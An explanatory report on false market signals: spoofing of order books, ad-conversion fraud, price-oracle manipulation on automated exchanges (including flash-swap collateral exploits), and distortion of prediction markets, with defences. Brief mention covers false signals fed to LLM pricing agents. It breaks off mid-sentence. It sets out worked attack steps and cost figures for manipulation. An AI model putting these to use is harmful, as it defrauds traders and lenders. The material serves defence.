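# False market signals: how adversaries mislead learning systems in deployment, and how to defend them

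## What market signals are and how a learning system can be misled by them

A market signal is any observation from a market that a person or program uses to form a belief or choose an action, such as a buy order, a price, an ad click, a hotel booking or a news item. Firms now leave much of this work to software. Trading algorithms read the orders on an exchange and decide what to buy. Automated bidders estimate what an advertising slot is worth, and forecasting systems estimate tomorrow's demand for rooms or electricity. Agents built on large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, can read market reports and set prices. These systems are all learners, meaning deployed systems whose beliefs or decisions depend on market signals. A belief here is an estimate that the system acts on, such as the chance that a click leads to a sale.

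Most of these signals come from other market participants, some of whom profit when the learner's estimates are wrong. They can usually mislead it without breaking into any system, because anyone with an account can place an order and anyone with a browser can click on an ad.

### The learning loop

All these systems repeat the same four steps. The learner observes the market, updates a belief, acts on it and observes the result, which becomes part of what it learns from. *A Classification of Feedback Loops* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) sets out this loop formally. A lender, for example, wants to know an applicant's ability to repay, denoted θ. It cannot observe θ, so it uses measurable features x, such as a credit score. A model uses x to predict the chance of repayment, and the lender grants the loan if that chance is above a threshold. The borrower later repays or defaults, and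 the lender adds the features and outcome to the data it uses to retrain the model.

Most of the trouble arises because the lender needs to know θ but observes only x, which the applicant can partly control.

### Three markets

A limit order on an exchange states a quantity and the highest price at which a trader will buy or the lowest at which the trader will sell. If it matches an order already waiting, the trade happens at once. Otherwise it stays in the limit order book, the public list of waiting buy and sell orders, until another order matches it or the trader cancels it. A long queue of buyers suggests that the price may rise, so traders have reason to read the book. *Spoofing the Limit Order Book* (Wang, Hoang and colleagues, 2021) simulates traders who do. Each one uses the orders from the last few trades to estimate the chance that an order at a given price would go through, then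 picks the price that maximizes profit multiplied by that chance. For example, a buyer who values a share at 100 might estimate a 30% chance of buying at 97 and a 60% chance at 98. The expected profit is 0.9 from bidding 97 and 1.2 from bidding 98, so the buyer bids 98, but an adversary who can change the estimated chances can change that bid.

Online advertising runs on auctions that take a fraction of a second. The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *What is Real Time Bidding* describes how, when someone opens a web page or an app, an exchange broadcasts data about that person to automated bidders, which decide whether to bid on an advertiser's behalf. Search engines hold similar auctions for space on their results pages. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) explains the one behind Microsoft's Bing. The engine multiplies each bid by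 its estimate of the chance of a click, and the highest products win the space. Each winner pays per click the smallest bid that would have left the result unchanged. If one advertiser bids $2 with a 5% chance of a click and another bids $3 with a 2% chance, their scores are 0.10 and 0.06. The $2 bidder wins and pays $1.20 a click, because $1.20 × 5% equals the other bidder's score of 0.06.

The engine learns who clicks, and on the other side of the market, the advertiser's bidder learns which clicks turn into conversions, meaning purchases or whatever else the advertiser is paying for. Google's *About Smart Bidding* describes such a bidder, which sets a bid for each auction using past conversion data and details such as the device, the location and the website where the ad would appear.

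Demand forecasting systems take their signals from scattered sources, such as bookings, searches and meter readings. A hotel estimates how many guests will book at each price and sets its rates accordingly. A grid operator estimates how much electricity customers will use each hour and arranges for enough power stations to run. In a recent variant, an LLM both estimates demand and sets prices. *Market Signal Injection* (Lee and Park, 2026) simulated markets of two or three firms. Each firm's agent receives recent prices, its own past profits and sometimes other market information, then sets a price for the next round, which becomes a signal to its rivals.

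### What makes a signal false

A false signal is one that someone produces to give the learner a wrong belief. Its literal content can be true. For example, an order on an exchange is a real offer for as long as it rests in the book, because anyone may accept it. But a trader who places the order intending to cancel it, so that others misjudge supply or demand, has produced a false signal, a practice called spoofing. In 2013 guidance, the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) warned that even unexecuted bids can disrupt trading by "sending false signals to the marketplace".

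Noise can do just as much harm, but nobody intends it. Google's *Use data exclusions for conversion data outages* gives the example of a tracking tag in the wrong place on a website, which makes the advertiser's conversion counts wrong. An automated bidder could suffer the same damage from that tag as from a fraudster's fake purchases. Unlike the tag, though, a fraudster changes behaviour when an engineer installs a filter.

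Honest strategic behaviour is harder to distinguish from a false signal. A buyer who waits for a sale is acting strategically and reduces the shop's revenue, but the shop's forecaster correctly records that this buyer would not pay full price today. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) describes shoppers who adjust their web browsing to resemble people with a low willingness to pay, so that an algorithm will offer them a lower price. Like the patient buyer, they want to pay less, but they leave the seller with a false belief about them. In the notation of the lending example, the question is whether x still tracks θ. Paying off debts raises both, while opening and closing accounts purely to lift a credit score may raise only x.

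Stealing a trading firm's data or code is a different problem from misleading the firm. The theft itself doesn't change what the firm believes, though it may make the firm easier to fool later. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies extracting a model or its training data as a privacy attack, separate from attacks that change a model's output. It leaves break-ins to ordinary cybersecurity.

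The definition must also allow for a trader who cancels an order after really changing their mind. Suppose a trader offers to buy 500 shares, reads a profit warning ten seconds later and withdraws. The order was not a false signal, because a learner that counted those 500 shares as demand was right to do so for ten seconds, and the withdrawal is true information as well. US law likewise distinguishes spoofing from cancelling an order because of something that happened after it was placed. The CFTC's guidance exempts good-faith cancellations and requires an intent to cancel that goes beyond recklessness, though it adds that a single order can be enough for a violation and that a partial fill is no automatic excuse. In *United States v. Michael Coscia*, the 2017 appeal of a futures trader whom a jury had convicted of spoofing, the court held that the intent must exist when the trader places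 the order.

A learner cannot observe intent, and nearly all traders cancel orders. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which traders cancelled 95% of limit orders on the NASDAQ exchange, and Coscia argued on appeal that high-frequency traders cancel 98%. The jury had evidence that no learner has. The programmer who wrote Coscia's software testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act like a decoy, and that the large orders were built to avoid being filled. Even with such evidence, intent can be hard to judge. The law firm Katten points out that under the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's guidance a trader may cancel because market conditions seem to have changed, while the exchange may read the same cancellation as evidence that the trader never meant to trade. A learner can only use patterns, such as the size of orders and how often similar ones end in a trade, so it will sometimes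 misjudge an honest trader.

### Misleading one decision or many

A decision-time attack is a false signal that changes the learner's current decision but not its stored model. Suppose a rival feeds a shop's pricing program a false competitor price of $8 for one afternoon. The program cuts the shop's price from $10 to $8. By the next morning the false price is gone, and the program charges $10 again because its model has not changed.

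Poisoning is a false signal that enters the data, memory or parameters the learner keeps, and so affects later decisions. Suppose someone makes 200 hotel bookings in invented names for a weekend in March. If the forecaster records them as real demand, its forecast for that weekend next year starts too high, even if the person makes no more false bookings.

NIST distinguishes poisoning from evasion by when they happen. Poisoning happens while developers train a model, and evasion, NIST's term for altering a model's input to change its prediction, happens once the model is in use. This distinction works well for an image classifier that is trained once and then shipped, but many market learners don't have separate stages because they retrain on data collected during use. If the shop's program saves the afternoon's quotes and retrains on them overnight, the false $8 quote becomes poisoning with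 no further effort from the rival. Even if the shop deletes the quote before retraining, its records still contain a batch of sales at $8. Those sales are genuine, so a check for fake data won't remove them, even though they happened only because of the attack.

An LLM agent can carry an error forward without retraining. In Lee and Park's set-up, the text the agent reads each round includes recent prices and profits. If a misleading comment pushes the agent's price down in round 10, the text for round 11 will include that lower price and whatever its rivals did in response, even if the comment is gone.

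The boundary between decision-time attacks and poisoning depends partly on how long the learner keeps data. Wang and colleagues class spoofing as a variant of decision-time attack, and nothing changes permanently in their simulated traders. But those traders keep a record of orders from recent trades, and a false order biases their bids until it drops out of the record. By the definition above, that is very short-lived poisoning. Other learners take longer to recover. Google warns advertisers that if a conversion-tracking fault affects a week or more of clicks, performance may fluctuate for one to two conversion cycles (a cycle is roughly the time from click to sale), even when they use a tool to exclude the bad days. That warning concerns accidents the advertiser has noticed, whereas an attacker would presumably try to avoid detection.

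### How the learner's own actions reinforce the error

A learner's actions in a market also determine which data it gets next. Pagan and colleagues describe this as a gate. A lender learns whether a person repays only if it grants the loan, so its data never include the people it turned down. Bottou and colleagues note the same effect in advertising, where an engine's choice of ads changes the data it later trains on.

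Suppose an automated bidder splits 1,000 clicks evenly between an honest website, where 2% of clicks lead to a sale, and a fraudulent one, where no clicks lead to a sale but the owner fakes conversions on 4% of them. The bidder records 10 real conversions and 20 fake ones. Because the fraudulent site appears to convert twice as well, the bidder moves 800 of its next 1,000 clicks there, and then records 4 real conversions and 32 fake ones. The fake share of its new data rises from 67% to 89% because more of the advertiser's spending now goes to the fraudulent site, even though the rate of faking there hasn't changed.

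An underestimate can last without further effort from the attacker. If an attacker makes a good website look worthless, the bidder stops buying there and gets no new data to correct the mistake. An overestimate is easier to correct once the attacker stops, because the bidder keeps buying, sees that the clicks don't produce sales, and lowers its estimate. This fits the finding of Pagan and colleagues that feedback loops can perpetuate, strengthen or reduce a bias. A defender needs to know which kind of loop the system has. The worst kind occurs when a learner never retries options it has rejected.

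### The cost of ignoring signals

The simple rule of ignoring any signal that other people can fake would deprive a learning system of useful information, because a signal worth learning from is also worth faking.

Frankel and Kartik put this into a small model. A decision-maker wants to match a decision to some quantity η that it cannot observe, and has only an observation x that people can inflate. It uses the rule

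decision = βx + β₀,

where β measures how heavily the decision leans on x, and people respond by showing

x = η + mβγ.

Here m is how easy x is to manipulate and γ is a person's gaming ability. People inflate x more when the decision relies on it more. The decision-maker could subtract the inflation if it were the same for everyone, but γ differs from person to person, so a high x may come from a high η or a high γ. As a result, x becomes less informative as the decision relies on it more.

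In their illustration, data from before anyone had a reason to cheat give an estimate of β = 1. Once people respond to the rule, that figure is too high. Repeated re-estimation settles at a lower β, say 0.7, where the data people generate in response to the rule yield the same β again. The best choice is lower still, say 0.6. Reduced gaming at 0.6 improves the data enough to justify a β of about 0.75, but the decision-maker has to stay at 0.6 because raising β would bring the gaming back.

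The model's equations also give the expected squared error. If η and γ are uncorrelated and β₀ cancels the average inflation, this error, as a share of the natural variation in η, is about 0.87 at β = 1, 0.30 at β = 0.7 and 0.27 at β = 0.6. Ignoring x gives an error of 1. With these numbers, trusting the signal completely is only slightly better than ignoring it, and partial trust is far better than either. The numbers are illustrative, and a signal that is easier to fake would call for a smaller β.

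The advice to keep β low applies only to a decision-maker large enough that people adjust their gaming to its rule. Frankel and Kartik observe that one bank among many would put itself at a disadvantage by underusing credit data. The same should hold for a single trader on a busy exchange, whose caution will hardly change how profitable spoofing is.

Simulations by Wang and colleagues support this. They let traders choose between strategies that learn from the order book and strategies that ignore it, then looked for mixtures in which no trader would gain by switching. When they added a spoofer, fewer traders chose to learn from the book, but in most of the simulated markets some still did. Spoofing generally reduced the traders' total gains. Even so, markets with learning traders mostly did better than markets in which no trader learned from the book. Before any spoofing, the exceptions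 were two crowded markets in which each trader's own information about the security's value was very poor.

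## Ranking a system's inputs by what they cost to fake

How much a learner should trust a signal depends largely on what it would cost to fake. A defender can start by working out that cost for every input, in five steps.

1. List every input, including indirect ones. A pricing program that reads a market report also depends on whatever the report's publisher read.
2. Write down who can move each input. Anyone can post a review, but usually only the customer at an address can change how much electricity its meter records.
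3. Estimate what it costs to move the input, both slightly and a lot.
4. Measure how far the decision moves in response. An engineer can run a copy of the system on past data, change one input and compare the outputs. If a hotel's software raises the room rate only after 50 extra bookings, then a false rate costs as much as 50 false bookings.
5. Work out who gains from the wrong decision, and how much. The gain may lie outside the market. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, note that politicians have often bet on themselves to make their chances of election look better.

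An attack pays when

gain > cost of moving the signal + expected penalty,

where the expected penalty is the chance that a court or regulator punishes the attacker, multiplied by the size of the punishment. The most urgent inputs are those where the left side exceeds the right by most. A signal that is free to fake but hardly affects any decision can wait.

Müller, Moumeni and Messaoudi (2026), in *Cost of Manipulation in AMM-Based Oracles*, set a stricter target for the price feeds they study. They want manipulation to cost far more than the largest possible gain, without relying on any penalty. That seems right for most defenders, since their estimates of both the cost and the gain will be rough.

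### Cheap and expensive signals

| Signal | Who can produce it | What a false one costs | What makes it cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post or review | Anyone with an account | Almost nothing | Software that writes it |
| Quote or unfilled order | Anyone with a trading account | Nothing, unless someone accepts it | Cancelling quickly |
| Ad click | Anyone with a browser | Very little | Software that clicks |
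| Completed trade | Any trader | Fees, plus the loss from trading at a bad price | Trading with oneself, or reversing the trade |
| Paid purchase | Any customer | The price paid, less what the item is worth to the buyer | A refund |
| Metered electricity use | The customer at that meter | The bill for the extra electricity | Shifting use that would have happened anyway |

The first three signals are cheap to fake because the sender commits no money or can withdraw the commitment. The last three are usually expensive to fake, but only if the attacker can't get the money back. A hotel that offers free cancellation until the day of arrival makes its bookings cheap to fake, so its forecaster should probably give them less weight than prepaid bookings.

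### The cost of moving a price

Automated cryptocurrency exchanges clearly show the difference between money spent and money lost, because their prices follow a published formula. *Uniswap v2 Core* (Adams, Zinsmeister and Robinson, 2020) describes one of the best-known exchanges. Traders deal with a pool that holds two assets, and every trade must leave the product of the two holdings unchanged, ignoring fees. The price is the ratio of the holdings. Other programs, such as automated lenders, can read that price and act on it.

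Suppose a pool holds 1,000 tokens and $2,000,000. The price is $2,000 a token, and the product of the two holdings is 2 billion. To double the price to $4,000, an attacker must buy tokens until the pool holds about 707 tokens and $2,828,000, the only holdings that give that price and keep the product at 2 billion. The attacker pays about $828,000 for 293 tokens. At the true price of $2,000, those tokens are worth $586,000, so the attacker has lost about $243,000.

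Müller and colleagues give the general formulas. For a pool holding y₀ dollars and a price pushed up by a factor r,

trade size = y₀(√r − 1)

loss = y₀(√r + 1/√r − 2).

The loss is proportional to the size of the pool, but for small distortions it rises much faster than the distortion. Moving the same pool's price by 5% costs about $1,200, so a learner that changes its decision after a 5% move is about 200 times cheaper to mislead than one that responds only to a doubling.

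The $243,000 goes to arbitrageurs, traders who profit from price differences between markets. They buy 293 tokens elsewhere for $586,000 and sell them to the pool for $828,000, which returns the pool's price to $2,000. An attacker who can sell the tokens back before any arbitrageur acts recovers the $828,000 and pays only fees. At the 0.3% per trade that Adams and colleagues describe, the fees come to under $5,000.

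This is often possible on a blockchain, because one transaction can contain several steps that either all happen or all fail. Adams and colleagues describe an attacker who buys from a pool, triggers a payment that depends on the pool's price, and sells back in a single transaction. The attacker may not need $828,000, because the same exchange offers "flash swaps", in which a trader receives an asset, uses it elsewhere and pays for it at the end of the transaction.

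Such an attack can be profitable if a lender accepts these tokens as collateral, values them at the pool's current price and lends 80% of that value. The attacker deposits the 293 tokens, which the lender now values at $4,000 each, borrows $937,000 and never repays. The attacker spent $828,000, so the profit is about $109,000 before fees. A 10% chance of a $1.1 million fine would reduce the expected profit to about zero.

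The lender could also limit how much a false price can affect its lending. Each token brings the attacker a $3,200 loan but is worth only $2,000, a gain of $1,200. If the lender accepts no more than 200 tokens in total, an attacker can gain at most $240,000, slightly less than the cost of doubling the price. But the limit won't deter an attacker who already owns 200 tokens and can reverse the trade at once, because doubling the price then costs less than $5,000.

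A learner can also combine prices from several pools, but it should give larger pools more weight. Suppose it takes the median price of three pools, one holding $2,000,000 and two holding $100,000 each. An attacker can double the median by doubling the price in just the two small pools, for about $24,000. If the learner weights each pool by its size, the attacker must move the price in the large one, for $243,000. Müller and colleagues proved that if nobody trades between the pools, weighting by size makes a weighted median as expensive as possible to manipulate. If arbitrageurs keep all the pools at one price, the attacker has to move the price in all three, which hold $2.2 million in total, whichever weights the learner uses.

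### Averaging the price over time

Another defence is to average the price over a period, so that a false price must last to have much effect. The Ethereum blockchain processes transactions in batches called blocks, about one every 12 seconds. Uniswap's second version records the price at the start of each block, before anyone trades. An attacker must therefore leave the false price in place at the end of a block, where arbitrageurs can trade against it. According to Chaos Labs' *Uniswap V3 TWAP*, applications typically average over 30 minutes, or about 150 blocks.

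Uniswap's *Oracles*, a guide for developers, estimates the cost of moving such an average by adding up what the attacker would lose to arbitrage and fees in each block of the period. For the pool above, keeping the price doubled for 30 minutes, or 150 blocks, would cost about $36 million at $243,000 per block.

That estimate is too high. Mackinga, Nadahalli and Wattenhofer (2022), in *TWAP Oracle Attacks*, found that an attack confined to a single block costs less than one spread over many. To double a 150-block average with one false price, the attacker must multiply the price by 151, which costs about $21 million under the pool formula. The single-block attack is cheaper because, once the price has roughly tripled, each further increase costs less than the one before.

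The cost falls much further if the attacker controls two blocks in a row. Ethereum now chooses in advance which participant, called a validator, will assemble each block. Uniswap explains that a validator with two consecutive blocks can move the price at the end of the first and move it back in the second before any arbitrageur can trade. The attacker would pay only two sets of fees, roughly $135,000 for the 151-fold price, but would need to hold about $23 million for a few seconds.

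The type of average also matters. Uniswap's third version uses a geometric mean, which multiplies the prices together and takes a root, so a single block at 151 times the true price would raise a 150-block average by only 3.4%.

This protection also leaves honest users with out-of-date prices. Suppose the true price falls suddenly from $2,000 to $1,400. Ten minutes later, a 30-minute average is still $1,800. A lender that advances 80% of this figure will lend $1,440 against a token worth $1,400, so anyone can profit by borrowing and not repaying, without faking anything. *Ormer* (2024), a proposal for a different kind of price feed, identifies this problem with long windows and notes that short ones fail to filter out extreme prices. *ACon²* (2022) attributes an attack on the lender Inverse Finance to too short a window. The right length depends on how quickly the true price moves and how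 much money depends on it, so a lender with small loans in a volatile token may reasonably choose a shorter window than one with large loans in a stable token.

### Mango Markets

In October 2022 a trader, Avraham Eisenberg, used an inflated price to borrow about $110 million from Mango Markets, an automated trading and lending platform. DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* reports that he traded with himself to push up the price of MNGO, the platform's own token. He held contracts whose value depended on MNGO's price, and Mango's software accepted them as collateral at their inflated value. He then borrowed other customers' cryptocurrency against them, which prosecutors say he never intended to repay. Eisenberg called this a successful and legal trading strategy.

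The attack followed the same steps as the lending example above. The gain depended on how much Mango would lend at a given MNGO price, and the cost depended on how much trading it took to move that price, with nothing keeping the two in proportion.

The criminal case shows how uncertain the penalty can be. In 2024 a jury convicted Eisenberg of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud. In May 2025 Judge Arun Subramanian acquitted him of wire fraud and vacated the other two convictions. The government then had to decide whether to retry him on the two vacated charges, according to Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader’s Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025).

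On the wire fraud charge, the judge reasoned that Eisenberg had made no false statements to Mango. The platform had measured the collateral's value itself, it had no terms of service, and prosecutors had not shown that pressing its "borrow" button created a duty to repay. Prosecutors appealed, arguing in a December 2025 brief that the word "borrow" plainly implies repayment and that Mango's user guide set out what borrowers owed. The May 2025 decision is the latest reported ruling.

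Even after the ruling, price manipulation can be unlawful where software permits it. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) points out that Mango's rules had no bearing on the alleged manipulation of MNGO on other exchanges, which the court judged by its effect on the wider market. Still, more than three years after the loans, the government was trying to get a conviction reinstated. A defender estimating whether an attack would pay should probably set the expected penalty close to zero.

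### How long a false price lasts

The pool example assumes that arbitrageurs know the true price and correct the false one within seconds. In many markets nobody knows the true price, and a single cheap trade can have a lasting effect. Rasooly and Rozzi tested this on Manifold, a website where people bet on events such as elections. The price of a "yes" share there estimates the event's probability. Users bet with a play currency they could buy, or donate to charity, at 100 units to the dollar, but could not cash out.

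The researchers randomly assigned 817 markets to three groups. In one they bought "yes" shares until the price rose by 5 percentage points, in another they bought "no" shares until it fell by 5 points, and in the third they did nothing. They left out any market with fewer than 10 traders and any whose price would cost more than $2 to move. They then recorded prices every hour for 30 days, and again after 60 days.

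| Time after the bets | Gap between the "yes" and "no" groups |
|---|---|
| At once | 10 points |
| 7 days | 7.5 points |
| 30 days | 6.9 points |
| 60 days | 5.6 points |

More than half of the distortion remained after two months, although it had cost no more than $2 a market. That money was a stake, so the researchers could win it back if the bet was right.

They attribute this to other traders learning from the price. In their model, traders with firm opinions bet against a price that looks wrong, while traders who treat the price as evidence adjust their opinions towards it. In simulations where traders took their beliefs entirely from the price, the distortion never shrank.

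The differences between markets fit this account. Where the same question also appeared on Metaculus, another forecasting site, 47% of the distortion disappeared in a week, compared with 23% elsewhere, though the difference was only weakly significant. Markets with an above-median number of traders also recovered faster, losing 33% of the distortion in a week, compared with 17% in the rest. The researchers did not assign these features at random, so something else about the markets may explain part of the differences.

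Play money could have made traders careless, so Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the experiment in 110 Manifold markets whose currency users could exchange for dollars. They moved prices by 4 points, spending an average of $15.72 a trade. The gap between the groups seemed to close faster than in the first experiment, but it persisted on all six days with full data.

These were small markets, and earlier research had found that manipulation fades quickly. In Colin Camerer's 1998 study of racetrack betting, the effect of large bets vanished within about 20 minutes, though Camerer cancelled the bets before the race. Nobody has run a comparable experiment on the largest prediction markets. Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that a distortion of the same size would last longer there, because undoing it would cost other traders more and because an expensive bet looks better informed.

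The ranking should therefore record how long a false signal lasts as well as what it costs to produce. Holding the pool's price at double its true value costs $243,000 every 12 seconds, whereas a few dollars can shift the probability implied by a thinly traded market for weeks. A system that reads prices from small markets should check them against an independent estimate, or give them little weight if none exists.

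## How false orders mislead trading algorithms

Spoofing works on traders who treat unfilled orders as evidence of supply or demand. Suppose the highest bid for a share is $50.00, the lowest ask (offer to sell) is $50.02, and a spoofer wants to sell 100 shares for more than $50.00.

1. The spoofer places a genuine order to sell 100 shares at $50.02.
2. The spoofer places a false order to buy 5,000 shares at $49.99.
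3. Trading algorithms that read the book now find far more shares wanted than offered, and estimate that the price will rise. Some raise their bids, and others buy at once at $50.02.
4. One of these purchases fills the genuine order.
5. The spoofer cancels the false order.

The spoofer has earned $2 more than they would have by selling at $50.00. The gain is very small, but a program can repeat the steps all day. Wang and colleagues describe an alleged case in which the whole sequence took 0.6 seconds. A spoofer who wants to buy cheaply does the reverse, placing false sell orders to push the price down.

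The spoofer has to price the false order close enough to the market that algorithms react to it, but not so close that it is likely to trade. At $50.00, it would be among the first to trade, and one large seller could leave the spoofer with 5,000 unwanted shares. At $49.99, sellers must first fill every order waiting at $50.00, which gives the spoofer time to cancel. An order at $45 would be even safer, but few algorithms would react to it.

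### A trader that learns from the book

The learners in Wang and colleagues' simulations use a method called heuristic belief learning. Their record of recent orders covers the last two to eight trades, depending on the version. A seller estimates the chance that an order at price P will trade as

f(P) = (accepted asks at P or higher + bids at P or higher) ÷ (the same two counts + rejected asks at P or lower).

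An ask at price P would probably have traded if someone recently sold at a higher price or offered to buy at P or more. It would probably have failed if an ask at a lower price found no buyer.

Suppose the record holds 3 accepted asks, 2 bids and 5 rejected asks that count towards some price P. The seller estimates the chance of selling at P as 5 ÷ 10, or 0.50. A spoofer then adds bids for 200 units at P or slightly higher. The estimate rises to 205 ÷ 210, or about 0.98, although nobody has bought anything more.

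This jump affects only prices no higher than the false bids, and the spoofer keeps those bids below the best genuine one. At such prices the seller could already sell at once, and for more. The false bids must therefore raise market prices in some other way, and the main one is through buyers. A buyer's estimate mirrors the seller's:

f(P) = (accepted bids at P or lower + asks at P or lower) ÷ (the same two counts + rejected bids at P or higher).

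*The Effect of Liquidity on the Spoofability of Financial Markets* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) explains that learning algorithms count a spoofer's unfilled bids as rejected bids. After 200 such bids at one price, a buying algorithm estimates that any lower bid has no chance of being filled.

For example, a buyer might value the security at 100 while the best bid is 97 and the spoofer has placed bids for 200 units at 96.

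| Buyer's bid | Chance without the false bids | Expected profit | Chance with them | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 6 ÷ 10 = 60% | 2.40 | 6 ÷ 210 = 3% | 0.11 |
| 97 | 6 ÷ 9 = 67% | 2.00 | 67% | 2.00 |
| 98 | 7 ÷ 10 = 70% | 1.40 | 70% | 1.40 |

The buyer now bids 97 instead of 96. If another trader then bids 98, the spoofer moves the false bids up to 97. A bid of 97 then looks hopeless too, so the next buyer with the same record bids 98.

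Quick cancellation weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. An order that waits for less than 200 time steps, the average gap between a trader's visits to the market, counts as only part of a rejection. If the spoofer cancels after 20 steps, the 200 false bids count as 20 rejections. The buyer then estimates that a bid of 96 has a 20% chance of being accepted and an expected profit of 0.80, so 97 is still the better bid.

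False bids can also mislead sellers after the spoofer has cancelled them. Suppose the best bid rises briefly to 100, with false bids at 99, and then falls back to 97. The bids at 99 stay in the seller's record until enough new trades have happened. A seller using the formula would estimate the chance of selling at 99 as 0.98 when it should be 0.50, and would hold out for that price. The formula gives estimates only at prices in the record, and the trader draws a smooth curve between them, so a large change at one price can also alter the estimates at nearby prices.

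### Effects on prices and profits

Wang and colleagues ran this learner in markets of 28 or 65 traders. Their nine environments combined three sizes of random shock to the security's true value with three levels of error in each trader's private estimate of it. Each session lasted 10,000 time steps. From step 1,000, the spoofer kept a buy order for 200 units one tick (the smallest price step) below the best bid. Without a spoofer, each side of the book held an average of only 12 units in the smaller market and 30 in the larger.

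The set-up favours the spoofer. Nobody can ever fill the false order, because ordinary traders deal in single units and the spoofer reacts instantly to every change.

The researchers ran 20,000 pairs of sessions for each market, with the sessions in each pair identical except for the spoofer. Spoofing raised prices in every environment with learning traders, and raised them more with 28 traders than with 65. The rise tended to grow when most traders were learners, because each learner's higher bid became evidence for the others. Traders who ignored the book did not change their orders, which partly corrected the price when they were the majority. The effect faded towards the end of a session, as traders relied more on the private estimates they had accumulated.

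| Market | Change in learners' total gains | Change in other traders' total gains | Net loss as a share of the greatest possible gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 traders | −184 | +19 | 0.9% |
| 65 traders | −238 | +40 | 0.5% |

Traders who ignored the order book gained because learners overpaid them. The spoofer did not trade in these runs, so the net loss came entirely from units ending up with traders who valued them less.

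In a separate test the spoofer also traded, buying one unit below its long-run average value and selling it later above that value. This trading earned 201.8 in the smaller market without spoofing and 206.1 with it. In the larger market the figures were 46.3 and 50.5. Spoofing added only about 4 in each market, though the increase was statistically significant. The spoofer earned most when it placed the false order directly behind the best bid, and less when it placed the order behind the second- or third-best.

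### Why traders keep learning from the book

Traders usually keep learning from the order book despite spoofing because the book pools all traders' private estimates. A spoofed book is still useful if it removes more error than the spoofer adds. Consistent with this, learning was most common when there were many traders, the true value was stable and private estimates were poor. Even without a spoofer, everyone ignored the book in two environments, both with 28 traders, large shocks and fairly good private estimates.

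The damage also tends to limit itself. When some learners start ignoring the order book, their orders no longer respond to the false bids, so the price moves less and the remaining learners lose less. Eventually, switching is no longer worthwhile. But enough learners remain to keep spoofing profitable, so Wang and colleagues conclude that getting rid of it takes active measures. They test hiding part of the book and making the learners harder to fool, which later sections cover.

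The researchers let traders choose from only eleven strategies, and warn that a strategy outside this set could overturn an equilibrium. The broader point still seems to hold, since it depends only on the order book remaining somewhat informative under attack.

### Evidence from real markets

Lee, Eom and Park (2013) had unusually detailed data from the Korea Exchange, covering every order and trade in a day and the account behind each one. According to Wang and colleagues, Lee's team found investors placing orders that had little chance of trading to make the order book look lopsided. García Arenas (2025) reports in *Information-based models in centralised and decentralised exchanges* that these investors earned substantial extra profits. They tended to choose volatile, low-priced shares in small companies whose managers disclosed little.

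The Korean study used fixed rules about the size and sequence of orders to identify spoofing, so it may have counted some honest traders as spoofers and missed spoofers who behaved differently. But studies of other markets found a similar pattern. A 2015 study of Taiwanese index futures, by a different Wang, found that spoofing was profitable and made prices more volatile. García Arenas also cites a study of Canadian shares in which spoofing increased volatility and slowed the market's response to new information.

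Spoofers in Korea placed their false orders deep in the order book, but in the simulations false orders worked best right behind the best bid. This is probably because the simulated spoofer always cancels in time. A real spoofer may be too slow, so it has to give up some influence on the price to reduce the risk that its false orders are filled.

The best-known case involves Navinder Singh Sarao, an independent high-frequency trader. US shares briefly lost about a trillion dollars in value in the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010. Nearly five years later, the US Department of Justice charged Sarao with 22 counts, including fraud and market manipulation. Before the crash, he had allegedly used a program to place about $200 million of orders that seemed to bet on a fall, and replaced or modified them 19,000 times before cancelling them. Gu and colleagues put his profit from spoofing at $40 million.

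Whether Sarao caused the crash is disputed. The CFTC concluded that his orders were responsible for significant imbalances in the order book. Wang and colleagues note that later analysis has cast doubt on his causal role, though many agree that such manipulation can make a market more fragile. The two positions are compatible, because an order can distort the book without causing a crash. The case is good evidence that one person can place false orders on a huge scale. But it is weak evidence about how far such orders move a large market, because researchers can't rerun 6 May 2010 without the spoofer, as they could in a simulation.

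### Which order books are easiest to spoof

A market is liquid if traders can buy or sell large amounts quickly without moving the price much. Gu and colleagues tested how liquidity affects spoofing by adding a market maker, a trader who continually offers both to buy and to sell. In their most liquid market, the market maker's orders started 8 ticks from the security's estimated value and were 10 ticks apart. In the least liquid, they started 128 ticks away and were 100 ticks apart. Each of the nine markets also had 12 belief learners, 12 traders who ignored the order book, and one spoofer.

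The researchers tried three spoofers, each of which placed a false bid for 200 units and a genuine ask for one unit. The simplest asked for one tick more than the estimated value. The second used the asking price that had earned the most in trial runs, and the third set its price by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards. The two improved spoofers earned far more than the simple one in illiquid markets, at the learners' expense. The best asking price was 140 ticks above the estimated value in the least liquid market and only 10 above it in the most liquid, where the spoofer had to rely on small, frequent profits.

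The market maker's orders protect learners in three ways:

- Asks close to the true value count in favour of moderate bids, which makes buyers less likely to conclude that only a high bid will succeed.
- When those asks go unfilled, they count as rejected, which leads learning sellers to ask for less.
- If bids do rise, the market maker's cheaper asks trade before the spoofer's.

For the same reasons, the simple spoofer partly defeated its own purpose. Its genuine ask was so low that the average price fell, and in most markets the learners did better than they would have without a spoofer.

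A spoofer's profit also depends on its speed. These spoofers could not react instantly, so traders sometimes filled their false bids. A spoofer that returned to the market, on average, every 50 time steps earned 13% to 35% more than one that returned about every 167.

Studies disagree about whether liquidity protects a market from spoofing. Gu and colleagues cite earlier work by Martínez-Miranda and colleagues, who found that liquidity helps spoofers because trades happen sooner. Both effects may be real, since fast trading helps a spoofer finish the sequence, while a deep book gives learners more genuine orders to weigh against the false ones. Spoofers in Korea preferred small companies, which fits Gu and colleagues' result, but spoofers in Taiwan preferred heavy trading. A firm should probably treat thin books as more dangerous without assuming that busy ones are safe.

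Fabre and Challet (2025), in *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks*, studied spoofing with real orders for bitcoin and ether on the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. They trained a neural network to predict how the price would move in the second after each new order. Its inputs give every past order a weight of

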